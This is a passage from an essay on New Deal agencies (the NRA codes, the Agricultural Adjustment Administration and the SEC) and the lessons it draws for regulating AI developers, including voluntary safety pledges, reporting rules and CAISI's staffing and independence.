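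Taylor and Klein use a simple model to explain what happened next. In slightly simplified notation, a firm will follow its code as long as

*pB + qF ≥ G + C*

The left side is the expected losses from cheating. *B* is the business a firm would lose along with its eagle, and *p* is the chance of losing the eagle. *F* is the loss from a fine or prison sentence, and *q* is the chance of getting one. The right side is the gains from cheating. *G* is the extra profit from undercutting rivals that obey the code, and *C* is the cost of complying, mostly higher wages.

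A $500 fine equaled 1,250 hours of pay at 40 cents an hour, so the penalty, *F*, was large for a small firm. But firms gradually learned that the government was unlikely to punish them, and shoppers were losing interest in the Blue Eagle. Once a few firms had cheated and gotten away with it, others followed. By the spring of 1934 the NRA had what historians call a compliance crisis, although the penalties had not changed.

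Taylor and Klein support this account with industry data in which output and wages varied with consumers' confidence in the eagle. A rise in interest rates would have made quick profits more tempting, but they rule out that explanation because rates fell slightly over the period. However, their evidence of early enthusiasm for the eagle is largely anecdotal, and they acknowledge that employers may have stopped believing that high wages would bring them more customers.

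The collapse in compliance makes it hard to say how the codes affected the economy. Taylor reports an estimate by Michael Weinstein that the Act raised prices by about 14 percent a year and cut national output by 3 to 6 percent a year. After separating the cartel rules from the wage increases and public spending that came with them, Taylor finds that the rules had no significant effect on prices or on the output of durable goods. Both findings could be partly right, because rules that did harm while firms obeyed them could have a small average effect if firms soon began to ignore them.

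### The shipping-container code

One of the few codes that worked covered the makers of cardboard shipping boxes. *The National Recovery Administration Reconsidered* (Berk, 2011) finds that compliance was high and that production, wages, employment and product variety all rose. The National Container Association's board elected the code authority's seven voting members, and Johnson could add up to three nonvoting members, so a more balanced authority cannot explain this success.

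Berk argues that the code helped manufacturers learn from one another. A box maker who does not know what each job costs may chase large orders that lose money. The code called for a standard method of cost accounting that every firm would have to follow. Firms also had to report their output, orders, stocks and wages to an impartial agent, who kept each firm's figures confidential and showed the industry only the combined figures. With better information about costs, firms could compete by working more efficiently or offering new kinds of boxes, instead of selling as many boxes as possible at any price.

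The box makers had earlier work to draw on, so they did not have to invent this system in a few weeks. The Federal Trade Commission had led accountants and trade associations in promoting such methods, and a textbook on cost accounting for the box industry had come out in 1925. The code also took over ten trade rules that the commission had approved in 1929, such as a ban on misrepresenting a box's strength. The NRA gave legal force to practices the industry already partly understood.

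The code still restricted price competition. It authorised open price lists and banned sales below cost, except to match a competitor. But Johnson suspended the waiting period before a new price could take effect, so a firm that cut its prices had a better chance of winning customers before its rivals responded.

The box makers were also lucky in their timing. According to the NRA's report on the code, they employed 13,200 people in April 1929, 10,800 in April 1933 and 16,400 in August 1933, nearly six months before the code was approved. Part of that rise came from the Blue Eagle agreement, but business was improving too. In Taylor and Klein's model, strong demand reduces the gain from cheating. Berk's case shows that an industry-run code could work, but the accounting system may explain only part of its success.

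### Panama Refining and Schechter

The NRA's first major defeat in the Supreme Court concerned oil. Texas and other states limited how much oil each producer could pump, and some producers pumped more and sold the extra "hot oil" across state lines. Section 9(c) of the Act let the president ban interstate shipments of hot oil, and the petroleum code made it an offence to pump more than the quota.

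When Roosevelt amended the petroleum code in September 1933, the amendment accidentally removed the paragraph that created the offence, and officials spent about a year enforcing a rule that was no longer in the code. They discovered the error while a challenge was on its way to the Supreme Court, and Roosevelt restored the paragraph in September 1934.

Producers had no official publication where they could look up the rule. Cuéllar and colleagues write that the justices expressed astonishment to the government's lawyer, Harold Stephens, that nobody had published the orders. In January 1935, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court struck down section 9(c) by eight votes to one because Congress had let the president ban the shipments without saying when or on what grounds. The missing paragraph did not decide the case.

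In another case, *United States v. Belcher*, the government asked the Court to settle a dispute about prices and product specifications in the lumber code. The president had approved the code on the basis of findings that an agency had never made. When the government realised this, Stanley Reed, the new solicitor general, asked the Court to dismiss the government's own petition.

The decisive case, *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, concerned a family firm that slaughtered and sold chickens in Brooklyn. Prosecutors charged the Schechters with breaking the New York area's poultry code by violating its wage and hour rules, letting customers pick individual birds, and selling an unfit chicken.

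The Court ruled unanimously for the Schechters on 27 May 1935. DocsTeach, a teaching site of the National Archives, lists unconstitutional delegation as the first of two grounds for the decision. The Act did not define "fair competition", so trade associations could propose almost any rule, and the president had almost unlimited discretion to approve it. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, the only dissenter in *Panama Refining*, called this "delegation running riot".

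The second ground was that Congress may regulate trade between states but not purely local business. Most of the chickens had come from other states, but the Court held that their interstate journey had ended in New York. The firm's wages and sales affected interstate trade only indirectly, so they were outside Congress's power.

The Act was due to expire three weeks later. Congress did not replace the code system, although it quickly passed a new farm programme after the Court struck down the first one.

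### Which defects were avoidable

Ordinary office routines could have prevented both the lost paragraph and the missing findings. Congress fixed the publication problem in July 1935 with the Federal Register Act, which requires the government to publish executive orders and generally applicable rules in one official journal. The government cannot enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual knowledge of it.

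Congress could also have avoided the delegation problem in *Panama Refining*. In February 1935, less than seven weeks after the decision, it passed a law that banned interstate shipments of hot oil instead of letting the president decide whether to ban them. The code system would have been harder to repair, because a standard broad enough to cover oil, chickens and pencils could give the president little guidance. A law limited to a few major industries could have been more precise, and Johnson's staff would have had time to read the codes.

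The commerce problem was mostly beyond the drafters' control. The government could have chosen a better test case than a Brooklyn slaughterhouse, but it might have lost even with a plainly national industry, since the Court also struck down a coal law in 1936.

Johnson could not have hired experienced industrial regulators in one summer, because the government had hardly any. Skocpol and Finegold write that by the time experts with their own ideas emerged inside the NRA, business leaders saw them as a threat. But Johnson could have put more workers and consumers on the code authorities and had an enforcement staff ready before the Blue Eagle campaign began. The NRA could also have collected figures directly from firms, as the Act allowed, and used them to check the associations' claims. Starting with fewer industries would have made all of this easier.

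### The comparison with AI companies' pledges

These histories of the NRA do not discuss AI, so any lesson for the accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is an inference. Like the industries under the NRA, those companies will write their own standards. Taylor and Klein's model suggests how such pledges could decay. Breaking a voluntary pledge carries no fine, so *qF* is zero, and a company would comply mainly to avoid losing business or goodwill if caught. But the two cases differ in important ways. The NRA's codes were binding law, so their decay shows that even legal penalties do little when firms do not expect the government to use them. The codes also fixed prices, which gave each firm an immediate profit from undercutting the others. A safety pledge does not create that temptation, although a company that skips a test may be able to release its model sooner. Six large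 companies are also much easier to monitor than all the shops and factories that displayed the NRA's blue eagle.

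## The Agricultural Adjustment Administration: a new programme inside an old department

Roosevelt signed the Agricultural Adjustment Act on 12 May 1933, five weeks before the law behind the industrial codes. Under the Act, the government paid farmers to plant less, hoping that smaller harvests would raise prices. The Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) ran the programme and had to start as fast as the NRA. But it started inside the Department of Agriculture, which already had economists, crop records and staff in the farm counties.

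Farmers had been in trouble for more than a decade. Many had borrowed to buy land during the First World War, before farm prices fell by half between May and December 1920. In 1933 there were 38.8 foreclosures per thousand farms, compared with an average of 3.2 between 1913 and 1920, according to a history by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *New Deal Agricultural Policies after Fifty Years* (Rasmussen, 1983) reports that in January 1933 the president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, traditionally the most conservative farmers' organisation, warned senators of "revolution in the countryside" within a year.

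### How the payments worked

The Act's goal was to give farm products the purchasing power they had between August 1909 and July 1914, when farmers had been doing well. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Butler* (1936) sets out the method. The money came from a tax on the first company to process a crop, such as a cotton mill, at a rate that depended on how far the crop's price had fallen behind:

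*tax per pound = fair price − current farm price*

*fair price = price in 1909–14 × (cost today of what farmers buy ÷ its cost in 1909–14)*

Suppose cotton had sold for 12 cents a pound in the base period and now sold for 8 cents, while the things farmers bought cost the same as before. The mill would pay a tax of 4 cents a pound. The proceeds went mainly to farmers who signed contracts to reduce their acreage. These farmers could gain from the payment and also from a higher price if enough others planted less.

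Both prices in the formula had to come from the department's own statistics. Stanley Reed, the solicitor general, told the justices that the department had been publishing farm prices for at least twenty years.

### What the department supplied

To pay a farmer for growing less, the AAA had to know how much the farm normally grew. The department's Bureau of Agricultural Economics had compiled crop and livestock records for years, and the AAA used them to work out each grower's allotment and payment. The AAA also hired many of the bureau's current and former economists.

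The Extension Service, a federal and state network of county agents who advised farmers, became the AAA's field organisation. Experts in Washington made the plans, and the agents helped organise local committees of farmers to carry them out. Skocpol and Finegold judge that building such a network from nothing in a few weeks would have been almost impossible.

These resources had taken seventy years to build. During the Civil War, Congress founded the department and gave the states land to support agricultural colleges. It added research stations in 1887 and federal support for the county agents in 1914, and the economics bureau followed in 1922. People moved between the colleges, the stations and the department, so by 1933 the country had a body of farm policy experts who had spent much of their careers in public service.

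Even so, the AAA's management was badly designed. Its first head, George Peek, wanted to sell surplus crops abroad, but his superior, Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace, wanted farmers to grow less. Peek insisted on a division of his own, so wheat, cotton, and corn and hogs each had two competing offices. Wallace and Roosevelt forced Peek out within a year, and his successor, Chester Davis, merged the divisions.

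### Skocpol and Finegold's argument

Skocpol and Finegold ask why the farm programme lasted and the industrial one did not, although two laws passed in the same spring gave the government similarly broad powers. The well-organised industrialists got the law they wanted, but then quarrelled among themselves and faced stronger unions and threats of more supervision. Farmers were less organised, and their associations still backed rival plans in 1932. Roosevelt's allies had to coax most of these associations into accepting production controls, and the Farmers' Union never did. Yet commercial farmers gained money and lasting political influence.

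Skocpol and Finegold explain this result by state capacity, which in 1933 was greater in farming than in industry. The result is hard to reconcile with the views of pluralists, who expect the best-organised groups to get their way, or Marxists, who expect capitalists to come out ahead.

Skocpol and Finegold also argue that the department's experts had their own ideas. The economist M. L. Wilson had promoted production controls before 1933 without winning over Congress or the farm organisations. Once the Act passed, he gave up the chance to become assistant secretary so he could run the AAA's wheat section. Wilson and his colleagues chose one workable programme from a statute that allowed several. Skocpol and Finegold think the AAA would have stalled if these experts had simply responded to each farm group's demands.

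Officials had no comparable experience of industry. As commerce secretary in the 1920s, Herbert Hoover added more than 3,000 employees to the Commerce Department, but he used many officials to encourage cooperation among trade associations, so it was mostly the associations that learned how to plan production. The secretary's office shrank, and the bureau that grew fastest worked mainly on exports. Skocpol and Finegold conclude that the NRA would have gained little from being part of the Commerce Department. Their case for using an existing department therefore depends on what the department already knows how to do.

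### Rival explanations

An obvious alternative explanation is that the government paid farmers to comply, while the NRA asked employers to raise wages at their own expense. The 1982 article does not test this explanation, and the payments clearly mattered. A farmer who ignored the programme could still benefit from the higher prices that other farmers' cuts produced, so the AAA had to make joining worthwhile. Payments were not always enough, and Congress later passed laws to force cotton and tobacco growers to cooperate. Payments also required good records, since farmers could otherwise claim money for crops they had never intended to plant. Because the AAA had both money and records and the NRA had neither, comparing the two cannot show which mattered more.

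The farm lobby's influence may explain how the Agricultural Adjustment Act passed, but it doesn't explain why the AAA could run the programme. Breimyer (1983), in *Agricultural Philosophies and Policies in the New Deal*, counts 32.4 million people on farms in 1933, about a quarter of the population. A Farm Bureau lawyer, Frederic Lee, drafted the bill with a department economist. But the Farm Bureau had lost many members in the late 1920s, as the political scientist Adam Sheingate explains in BackStory's *From Populists to Politicos*, and President Coolidge had twice vetoed the export plan that farm groups wanted. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *Class and Power in the New Deal*, credits the proposal to moderate Northern business leaders instead, but his account doesn't explain the AAA's ability to run the programme either.

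Divisions within industry are a weaker explanation for the NRA's failure, because they mostly emerged after the NRA began. Farmers had conflicts too, since higher corn prices raised costs for those who fed corn to hogs. Skocpol and Finegold argue that the AAA and the NRA had about equally hard jobs. The AAA had to coordinate millions of farms, but farmers made fewer decisions each year, and many industries had only a few large firms. The historian Ellis Hawley, reviewing the pair's 1995 book, is not fully persuaded. The difference in scope supports his doubt, since the original Act covered seven basic commodities while the NRA took on almost every industry at once. The NRA's failure may owe as much to that breadth as to its staff.

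Goldstein (1989), in *The impact of ideas on trade policy*, accepts much of Skocpol and Finegold's argument but gives more weight to a decade of debate over farm policy. The department could have supported several programmes, and at first it backed an export plan like Peek's. By 1933, Congress had considered many farm bills, and Hoover's Federal Farm Board had tried to support cotton and wheat prices. Industrial policy had received no such debate. The two explanations are compatible, because the department's economists helped to organise the debate.

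The AAA's economic success is less certain than its administrative success. A Brookings Institution study credited it with raising gross farm earnings by as much as $2 billion, but consumers paid for much of this through higher food prices. One of the study's three authors thought the AAA did little for general recovery. More recent research, summarised by the Cato Institute, attributes most of the rise in farm incomes in spring 1933 to the fall in the dollar. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist John Joseph Wallis finds the state-capacity argument compelling, but describes farm policy as the work of a coalition of experts, officials and farmers that served itself at the public's expense.

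### *Butler* and the replacement laws

The Supreme Court struck down the programme on 6 January 1936. The case began when the receivers of a cotton company, Hoosac Mills, refused to pay the tax. Taxpayers could not normally challenge government spending in court, but the receivers could because the Act made the tax part of the scheme for controlling production.

The majority held that this was not a true tax, because it took money from one group to benefit another. They accepted that Congress could spend for the general welfare on matters outside its other listed powers. But they held that farm production was for the states to regulate, and that Congress could not pay farmers to follow rules it had no power to impose. They also thought farmers had no real choice, because those who refused the payments would have to compete with neighbours who took them, and they called this "coercion by economic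 pressure". The vote was six to three, according to *Constitutional Law* (1936), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*.

Better statistics could not have cured that defect, but the department's expertise helped Congress recover from the defeat. In 1934 the AAA had set up a planning division, which was working on land use and soil conservation by 1935. Less than two months after *Butler*, Congress passed the Soil Conservation and Domestic Allotment Act, which paid farmers to conserve land, for example by growing grass or soil-enriching legumes instead of surplus crops. The plan also had the support of an organised group, the Farm Bureau, whose president had promised "neither surrender nor compromise".

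The new law lacked real production controls. A second Agricultural Adjustment Act, in 1938, allowed compulsory limits on sales under certain conditions and drew its money from the Treasury's general funds instead of a tax on processors. The Supreme Court upheld that programme in *Wickard v. Filburn* in 1942. Rasmussen found that the 1938 Act, though amended many times, was still in effect in 1983.

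### The cost to tenants

Sharecroppers grew much of the South's cotton in return for part of the crop. When a landlord planted less, he needed fewer sharecroppers. Under the AAA's cotton contract for 1934 and 1935, landlords were to keep the normal number of tenants as far as possible, and to let tenants of good conduct stay in their houses rent-free.

Jerome Frank, the AAA's general counsel, argued that landlords had to keep the same tenants. Cully Cobb, who ran the cotton section, replied that they had to keep only the same number and could replace any of them. Early in 1935 Wallace sided with Cobb and agreed that Davis should dismiss Frank and his allies.

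Later research supports Frank's fears. Depew, Fishback and Rhode, in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013), find that the programme played a significant role in displacing black and white sharecroppers, even though this broke the AAA's contracts. Whatley, in *Labor for the Picking* (1983), explains that government payments made land more valuable to control but did not secure tenants a share, so landlords replaced them with wage workers and machines. According to the Cato Institute, an agricultural economist at Cornell estimated that the AAA put about 2 million tenants and farm workers out of work. Job losses caused by the AAA are hard to separate from those caused by the Depression.

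The programme also strengthened the Farm Bureau, which expanded alongside the AAA's local administration. The Bureau later led the attack on the Farm Security Administration, which was in the same department and lent tenants money to buy farms. In its first year, the agency received 38,000 applications for these loans and made fewer than 2,000. Its head resigned under pressure in 1943. The Foundation for American Innovation blames the department's capture on a 1942 reorganisation, backed by the farm lobby, which replaced offices that had a concrete mission with offices that each performed a general function. The reorganisation may have made the capture worse, but landlords had already won the most important dispute in 1935.

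### What follows for CAISI

This history supports giving AI regulation to an existing body only if that body already has the knowledge a regulator needs. CAISI has skilled testers, but it has no equivalent of the crop records, because developers share their models by agreement. If Congress gave it licensing powers next year, it would depend on the companies for basic facts, much as the NRA did. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which Skocpol and Finegold thought too weak to help the NRA. The department has changed since then, so the comparison should be based on what CAISI and NIST can do now.

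One inference is that Congress should require reporting before it settles the harder question of licensing. It could require developers to report large training runs, test results and serious incidents in a standard form. A 1940 study that Skocpol and Finegold quote traced new farm policies to "undramatic research" and fact-gathering that coerced nobody. The farm economics bureau was only eleven years old in 1933, although it had absorbed older offices. AI regulators may not have even that long, but a few years of consistent records would still let them check a company's account against its rivals'.

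Staffing is a harder problem. Farm economists could build a career in public colleges and government, while many leading AI experts work for the companies CAISI tests. Better pay at CAISI would help, and so would publicly funded university posts for people who evaluate AI models.

A regulator inside a department is also exposed to that department's loyalties. Wallace settled both of the AAA's worst disputes, although Landis had predicted that a cabinet secretary's control over a regulator would be mostly nominal. Wallace ended the deadlock with Peek, and he sided against the lawyers who defended the tenants. A commerce secretary, whose department exists to promote business, could face a similar choice between a developer's release date and a tester's warning. The law could reduce the risk that the secretary favours the developer by stating exactly when a warning must delay a release, without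 a phrase like "as far as possible", and by letting testers take a dispute to someone outside the department.

Moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, as some lawmakers have discussed, would give it access to the national laboratories' scientists and supercomputers. That would be closer to the support the AAA found in the Department of Agriculture in 1933. But the laboratories want AI for their own research, so CAISI would still need the same protections there.

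## The Securities and Exchange Commission: built in stages, with private auditors

When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened in July 1934, much of its start-up work was already done. A division of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been administering the Securities Act of 1933 for about a year, and the SEC took over the division's best staff. Congress had also limited the SEC's job by leaving the auditing of companies to private accountants, whom the companies chose and paid. That decision later contributed to some of the worst failures in securities regulation.

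### From the Pecora hearings to the Securities Act

Roosevelt wanted two laws, one for the sale of new shares and bonds and one for the stock exchanges. Ferdinand Pecora's Senate inquiry supplied much of the case for both. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* describes the inquiry as the factual foundation for the reforms of 1933. It also notes that the Senate passed that year's banking bill while the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. was testifying. Judge and Awrey's *The Administrative State, Financial Regulation, and the Case for Commissions* credits the hearings with building public support as well. Senators could compel bankers to testify and hand over records. An inquiry with the same powers over AI developers could be useful before Congress decides what an AI regulator should do.

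Huston Thompson, a former FTC commissioner, modelled Roosevelt's first securities bill on state laws, and Congress found it too strict in some places and too lenient in others, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. Representative Sam Rayburn asked for a replacement. Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor with great influence over Roosevelt, gave the job of drafting it to James Landis and two other lawyers, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran.

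Landis later recalled taking the night train to Washington on a Thursday in early April, with classes to teach on Monday. By late Saturday the three men had a reasonable draft. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, thinks such stories exaggerate the haste. The men could finish a draft in a weekend because other people had already tried most of the ideas. Congress had considered several securities bills since 1919, thirty-eight state securities commissioners had written a model law, and the drafters started from the British Companies Act, which Cohen knew well. Landis himself said the Act contained "little that was novel in conception".

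The drafters could also leave details for later. Thompson had told senators that his bill was only about 30 pages long, compared with more than 300 for the British Act, and that the agency would fill in the rest by rule. The new bill kept that approach, and Roosevelt signed it on 27 May 1933.

### How disclosure worked, and why it needed fewer staff

A company that wanted to sell new shares to the public first had to file a registration statement. The statement described the business, its finances, the people who controlled it and the fees of the bankers selling the shares. An independent accountant had to certify the accounts. The company then waited 20 days while government examiners read the statement. If they found it false or incomplete, the agency could stop the sale. Buyers received the main facts in a prospectus. If the registration statement was wrong, they could sue the company,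 its directors, the bankers and the accountant.

Some states went further, with "blue sky" laws that let an official ban the sale of shares that seemed unfair to buyers. If a company wanted to sell shares in a gold mine, the official had to estimate how much gold was in the ground, what it would cost to dig out, and what a fair price for the shares would be. An examiner under the 1933 Act only had to find out whether the company had described its ore samples, debts and owners truthfully. The Act allowed a company to sell shares in a bad mine as long as it disclosed the mine's problems.

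That difference saved the government a lot of work. Companies collected the information at their own expense, and accountants checked the figures. The threat of lawsuits also discouraged lies that an examiner might have missed. The caseload was manageable too. The SEC Historical Society's *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the SEC* reports that companies filed about 450 registration statements a year on average, which is roughly nine a week.

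Disclosure does little good if nobody reads the documents. George O. May, the senior partner of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, wrote in 1933 that an investor who relied on specific statements in a prospectus was "a comparatively rare bird". In a busy market, a few such readers may be enough, because professional investors who read a prospectus can affect the price that everyone else pays.

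Disclosure would protect people from AI less well than it protects investors. An investor who dislikes a prospectus can refuse to buy, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack had no say in the model's use. Disclosures about the model would protect that patient only if they led a regulator, an insurer or a business customer to act.

Many companies objected even to disclosure. The FTC's form asked for detailed financial history, and according to Financial History (2023), Wall Street "had simply refused to function", claiming that the Act made new issues impossible. In 1934 Congress softened the liability rules, which had held directors and underwriters to the standard of a trustee looking after someone else's money. The new rules required only the care of a prudent person managing their own property. Wiesen cites the legal scholar Ernest Folk, who thought the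 changes had little substance and mainly calmed investment bankers whom the first version had "terrified".

### From a division to a commission

The FTC had investigated companies since 1914, so the 1933 Act could take effect without a new agency. Landis oversaw the FTC's new Securities Division. The second law, the Securities Exchange Act of June 1934, required companies listed on an exchange to publish regular reports, so disclosure no longer ended once they had sold their shares. It also created the SEC, which took over the FTC's securities work and supervised the exchanges, though the exchanges still policed their own members.

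The commissioners had set up three divisions by 17 July. Landis brought his most valuable assistants from the FTC, including Baldwin Bane, who soon ran the examination of registration statements. David Saperstein, Pecora's lieutenant in the Senate hearings, took charge of trading and exchanges. Bane's examiners included mining and petroleum engineers as well as lawyers and accountants, the SEC Historical Society notes, because a claim about an oil well is hard to check from a balance sheet.

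The SEC had only $300,000 for 1934, mostly from FTC funds, and shared the FTC's offices until October. The following year it received $2.3 million and opened eight regional offices, from New York to Seattle. When its first chairman left in September 1935, it had 692 employees, less than a quarter as many as the NRA had needed to oversee its codes. By 1941 the SEC had 1,678 employees.

That first chairman was Joseph Kennedy, the father of the later president. He had made a fortune on Wall Street, partly by joining pools, groups of traders who pushed up a share's price and then sold to the public. The 1934 Act banned that kind of manipulation, and reformers objected that Roosevelt had put a speculator in charge of policing speculators. Kennedy turned out to be a capable administrator who knew the tricks the SEC had to stop, hired reformers for senior jobs and raised the agency's budget. But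 one good appointment is weak evidence of what would happen if presidents regularly chose regulators from the industry, and Kennedy worked alongside commissioners such as Landis and Pecora who had no reason to protect Wall Street.

The SEC was unusually good at attracting lawyers. *Lawyers, Bureaucratic Autonomy, and Securities Regulation During the New Deal* (Ernst, 2009) finds that lawyers dominated securities regulation more than any other part of the New Deal's new government. Some had worked in large corporate firms. Others had the credentials for those firms, which excluded them because of their ethnicity, gender or race. Many of the young staff were Irish or Jewish, and they policed investment firms that might have refused to employ them. Professors helped with recruitment. John Burns, the general counsel, brought in Harvard students through his ties to Frankfurter, and William O.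 Douglas, who joined the SEC from Yale, recruited there.

Ernst also writes that the SEC gave private lawyers a stake in the new system. One likely reason is that companies now needed lawyers who understood it. SEC staff eventually wrote thousands of letters answering questions about the law, and one official, Milton Freeman, required a reply to every letter within three days. Under Douglas, the SEC also published preliminary rules for comment before adopting them. These practices took staff time, but a company that can get a quick answer has less reason to fight the agency in court.

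An AI regulator could reply as quickly as the SEC did, but it would struggle to hire the same way. Wall Street's prejudice and the Depression left young lawyers with few other good offers, while AI experts have plenty.

### Staff who leave for industry

In recent decades, movement between the SEC and the firms it regulates has become common. Critics worry that an enforcement lawyer will go easy on a bank that may later offer a job. But a lawyer might also impress future employers by building strong cases, and some scholars think the prospect of private work makes officials do their jobs better. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, say the research is inconclusive on whether departing staff have weakened the SEC.

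Cox and Thomas suggest that ordinary staff have few chances to do favours, because colleagues review their work at several levels. Cox and Thomas worry more about the directors who run the SEC's main divisions and decide what those divisions work on. Until the early 1980s, nearly all directors had risen through the staff. By the late 1990s, the SEC was increasingly recruiting them from the private sector.

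Cox and Thomas describe two well-known cases. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC from 2013 to 2017, had to withdraw from more than four dozen investigations because of her own or her husband's legal work, and this sometimes delayed settlements. In 2012 an earlier chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a plan to make money market funds safer after three commissioners refused to support it. Former SEC staff had lobbied against the plan, but Cox and Thomas say nobody can establish whether the lobbying caused it to fail. Hiring leaders from industry can create practical problems, as it did with White, but it is hard to prove the larger charge that such hiring changes policy.

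If Cox and Thomas are right, an AI regulator should apply its strictest conflict-of-interest rules to the few people who decide which models to test and which findings to pursue. A long ban on industry jobs for every tester would make hiring harder, and the research on SEC staff gives little reason to expect much benefit.

### The choice of court cases

The justices who struck down the NRA in 1935 were still on the Supreme Court when challenges to the securities laws began to arrive. The SEC looked for a good case to test those laws, and the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* reports that the agency believed it had found one in *Jones v. SEC*. Jones had filed a registration statement and then withdrew it after learning that the SEC was investigating the offering for fraud, but the SEC continued its investigation.

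The Court ruled against the SEC in 1936, six to three. Writing for the Court, Justice George Sutherland called the SEC's conduct arbitrary and odious and compared it to the Star Chamber, an English royal court notorious for secret and oppressive trials. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jones v. Securities & Exchange Commission 298 U.S. 1 (1936)*, the opinion's tone helped convince Roosevelt that the Court was prejudiced against the New Deal. But the ruling mattered little as constitutional law, because the Court had objected to one investigation and left the Securities Act standing.

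The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 posed a greater danger. It let the SEC reorganise the companies that controlled much of the country's electricity and gas supply, and they challenged the law in court. Pritchard and Thompson (2009) show in *Securities Law and the New Deal Justices* that the administration deliberately delayed a final ruling on the securities laws until Roosevelt had appointed new justices.

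The government chose to defend the 1935 Act in a case against Electric Bond and Share, a large utility group. It concentrated on the duty to register with the SEC, which was much easier to defend than the power to break up companies. In 1938 the Court upheld the duty with one dissent. Roosevelt had by then replaced two of the conservative justices, including Sutherland, but the SEC Historical Society notes that the majority did not need the vote of Stanley Reed, the newest justice. From 1935 to 1941 the SEC brought 312 lawsuits in federal courts and won 657 permanent injunctions.

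The SEC's lawyers were skilful, but they were also lucky to have allies on the Supreme Court. Reed had defended New Deal laws as solicitor general, Hugo Black had led the Senate fight for the utility act, and Frankfurter and Douglas would soon join them. Although a new agency cannot count on its allies becoming its judges, it can defend its most modest power first instead of defending everything at once.

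### How Congress chose private auditors

The first version of the 1933 bill would have had government auditors check the accounts of companies that sold securities, much as government examiners already did at banks. Colonel Arthur Carter, the managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and president of New York's society of certified accountants, went to the Senate to argue for private auditors.

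Carter said that independent accountants already audited 85 percent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange. He argued that they could do the work faster and more cheaply than newcomers from the government because they knew the companies' books. One senator suggested that the government hire five or six hundred members of Carter's organization. Carter doubted that good accountants would leave private practice and said that Washington would need more buildings to house them. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

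Wiesen's reading of the hearings suggests that the senators gave very little thought to the choice between private and government auditors. The chairman hurried Carter along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. When asked what auditors examined, Robert Healy, chief counsel of the FTC, which was about to administer the Act, answered, "I do not know what they do." Congress planned to pay for government audits out of registration fees, which would have covered only very limited checks. The senators barely discussed whether auditors could stay independent of the companies that paid them, a problem government auditors would have avoided.

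They had another chance in 1934, when Healy told the Senate committee that he hoped accountants would one day need a federal licence and report to shareholders instead of directors. The chairman replied that the committee had "enough to deal with now".

People have argued ever since about what Congress expected in return. A. A. Sommer, an SEC commissioner in the 1970s, said the accountants had won by assuring Congress that they could do the job. Wiesen finds that Carter relied more on the argument that the government would do it badly, and repeatedly warned that an audit was only an opinion. Wiesen's study was published by the accountants' professional institute, which had an interest in a modest view of auditors' duties. But the testimony Wiesen quotes supports this reading.

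The 1933 Act did make private auditors more accountable by letting investors sue them for negligence over a false registration statement, even though it was the company that had hired them. That gave auditors a reason to resist clients who wanted flattering figures. The Act probably did less to increase the number of audits. *Public Company Auditing Around Securities Exchange Act* finds that most public companies already had their accounts audited before the SEC required it, and that they tended to choose auditors who seemed independent and competent. Honest companies evidently wanted credible audits, so the SEC had more reason to worry about companies that wanted an audit in order to deceive people.

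### McKesson & Robbins

F. Donald Coster, the president of the drug company McKesson & Robbins, was really a swindler named Philip Musica. According to Time's *ACCOUNTING*, Coster hired Price Waterhouse in 1925 and used its audits to win the support of respectable bankers. The company's crude drug department supposedly held large inventories abroad. The inventories did not exist, but Coster made sure the paperwork was excellent. When the fraud came to light in 1938, a Price Waterhouse man exclaimed, "Why, that's the best-run department in the business."

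*Time* put the missing stock at $18 million. Henselmann and Hofmann calculate in *Case 1* that fake stock and fake customer debts made up more than 20 percent of the assets the company reported at the end of 1937. The auditors had collected letters from five supposed Canadian suppliers confirming that they were holding the drugs. The discovery came from inside the company, where treasurer Julian Thompson had become suspicious.

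The SEC opened hearings within weeks and produced a 501-page report. It found that accountants generally recommended visiting warehouses to see the stock and writing directly to customers to confirm what they owed. Many auditors did both, but the profession did not require either. Before the scandal, the SEC had mostly worried about how companies calculated their figures and had paid little attention to how auditors checked them. Kennedy had been less interested in specifying accounting rules than Healy, who was by then a commissioner.

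The auditors' dependence on their clients may not explain this failure. Price Waterhouse followed common practice, and government auditors following the same practice would probably have missed the fraud too. The auditors' main mistake was to trust documents that Coster could forge instead of going to look for the drugs. Some companies learned this quickly. The distiller Schenley decided that accountants could not be expected to know much about whiskey and hired engineers to inspect its $44 million of stock in person.

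### Enron and the audit oversight board

An auditor's dependence on its client played a clearer part in the collapse of Enron, an energy company that hid debts and exaggerated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Andersen risked losing both if it upset the company. Wiesen had already written in 1978 that small accounting firms, and small local offices of large ones, might depend on one or a few clients for their survival.

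After another huge fraud, at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited, and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of the firms' work and punishes violations. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and standards.

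This gave the profession an outside inspector 69 years after Barkley had asked Carter who would audit the auditors. But companies still pay their own auditors. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the watchdog group POGO, argues that the government should stop calling such auditors independent, and points out that the reform did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis is a harsh test of the PCAOB because it had many causes besides bad audits, but POGO's complaint about who pays the auditor is harder to answer.

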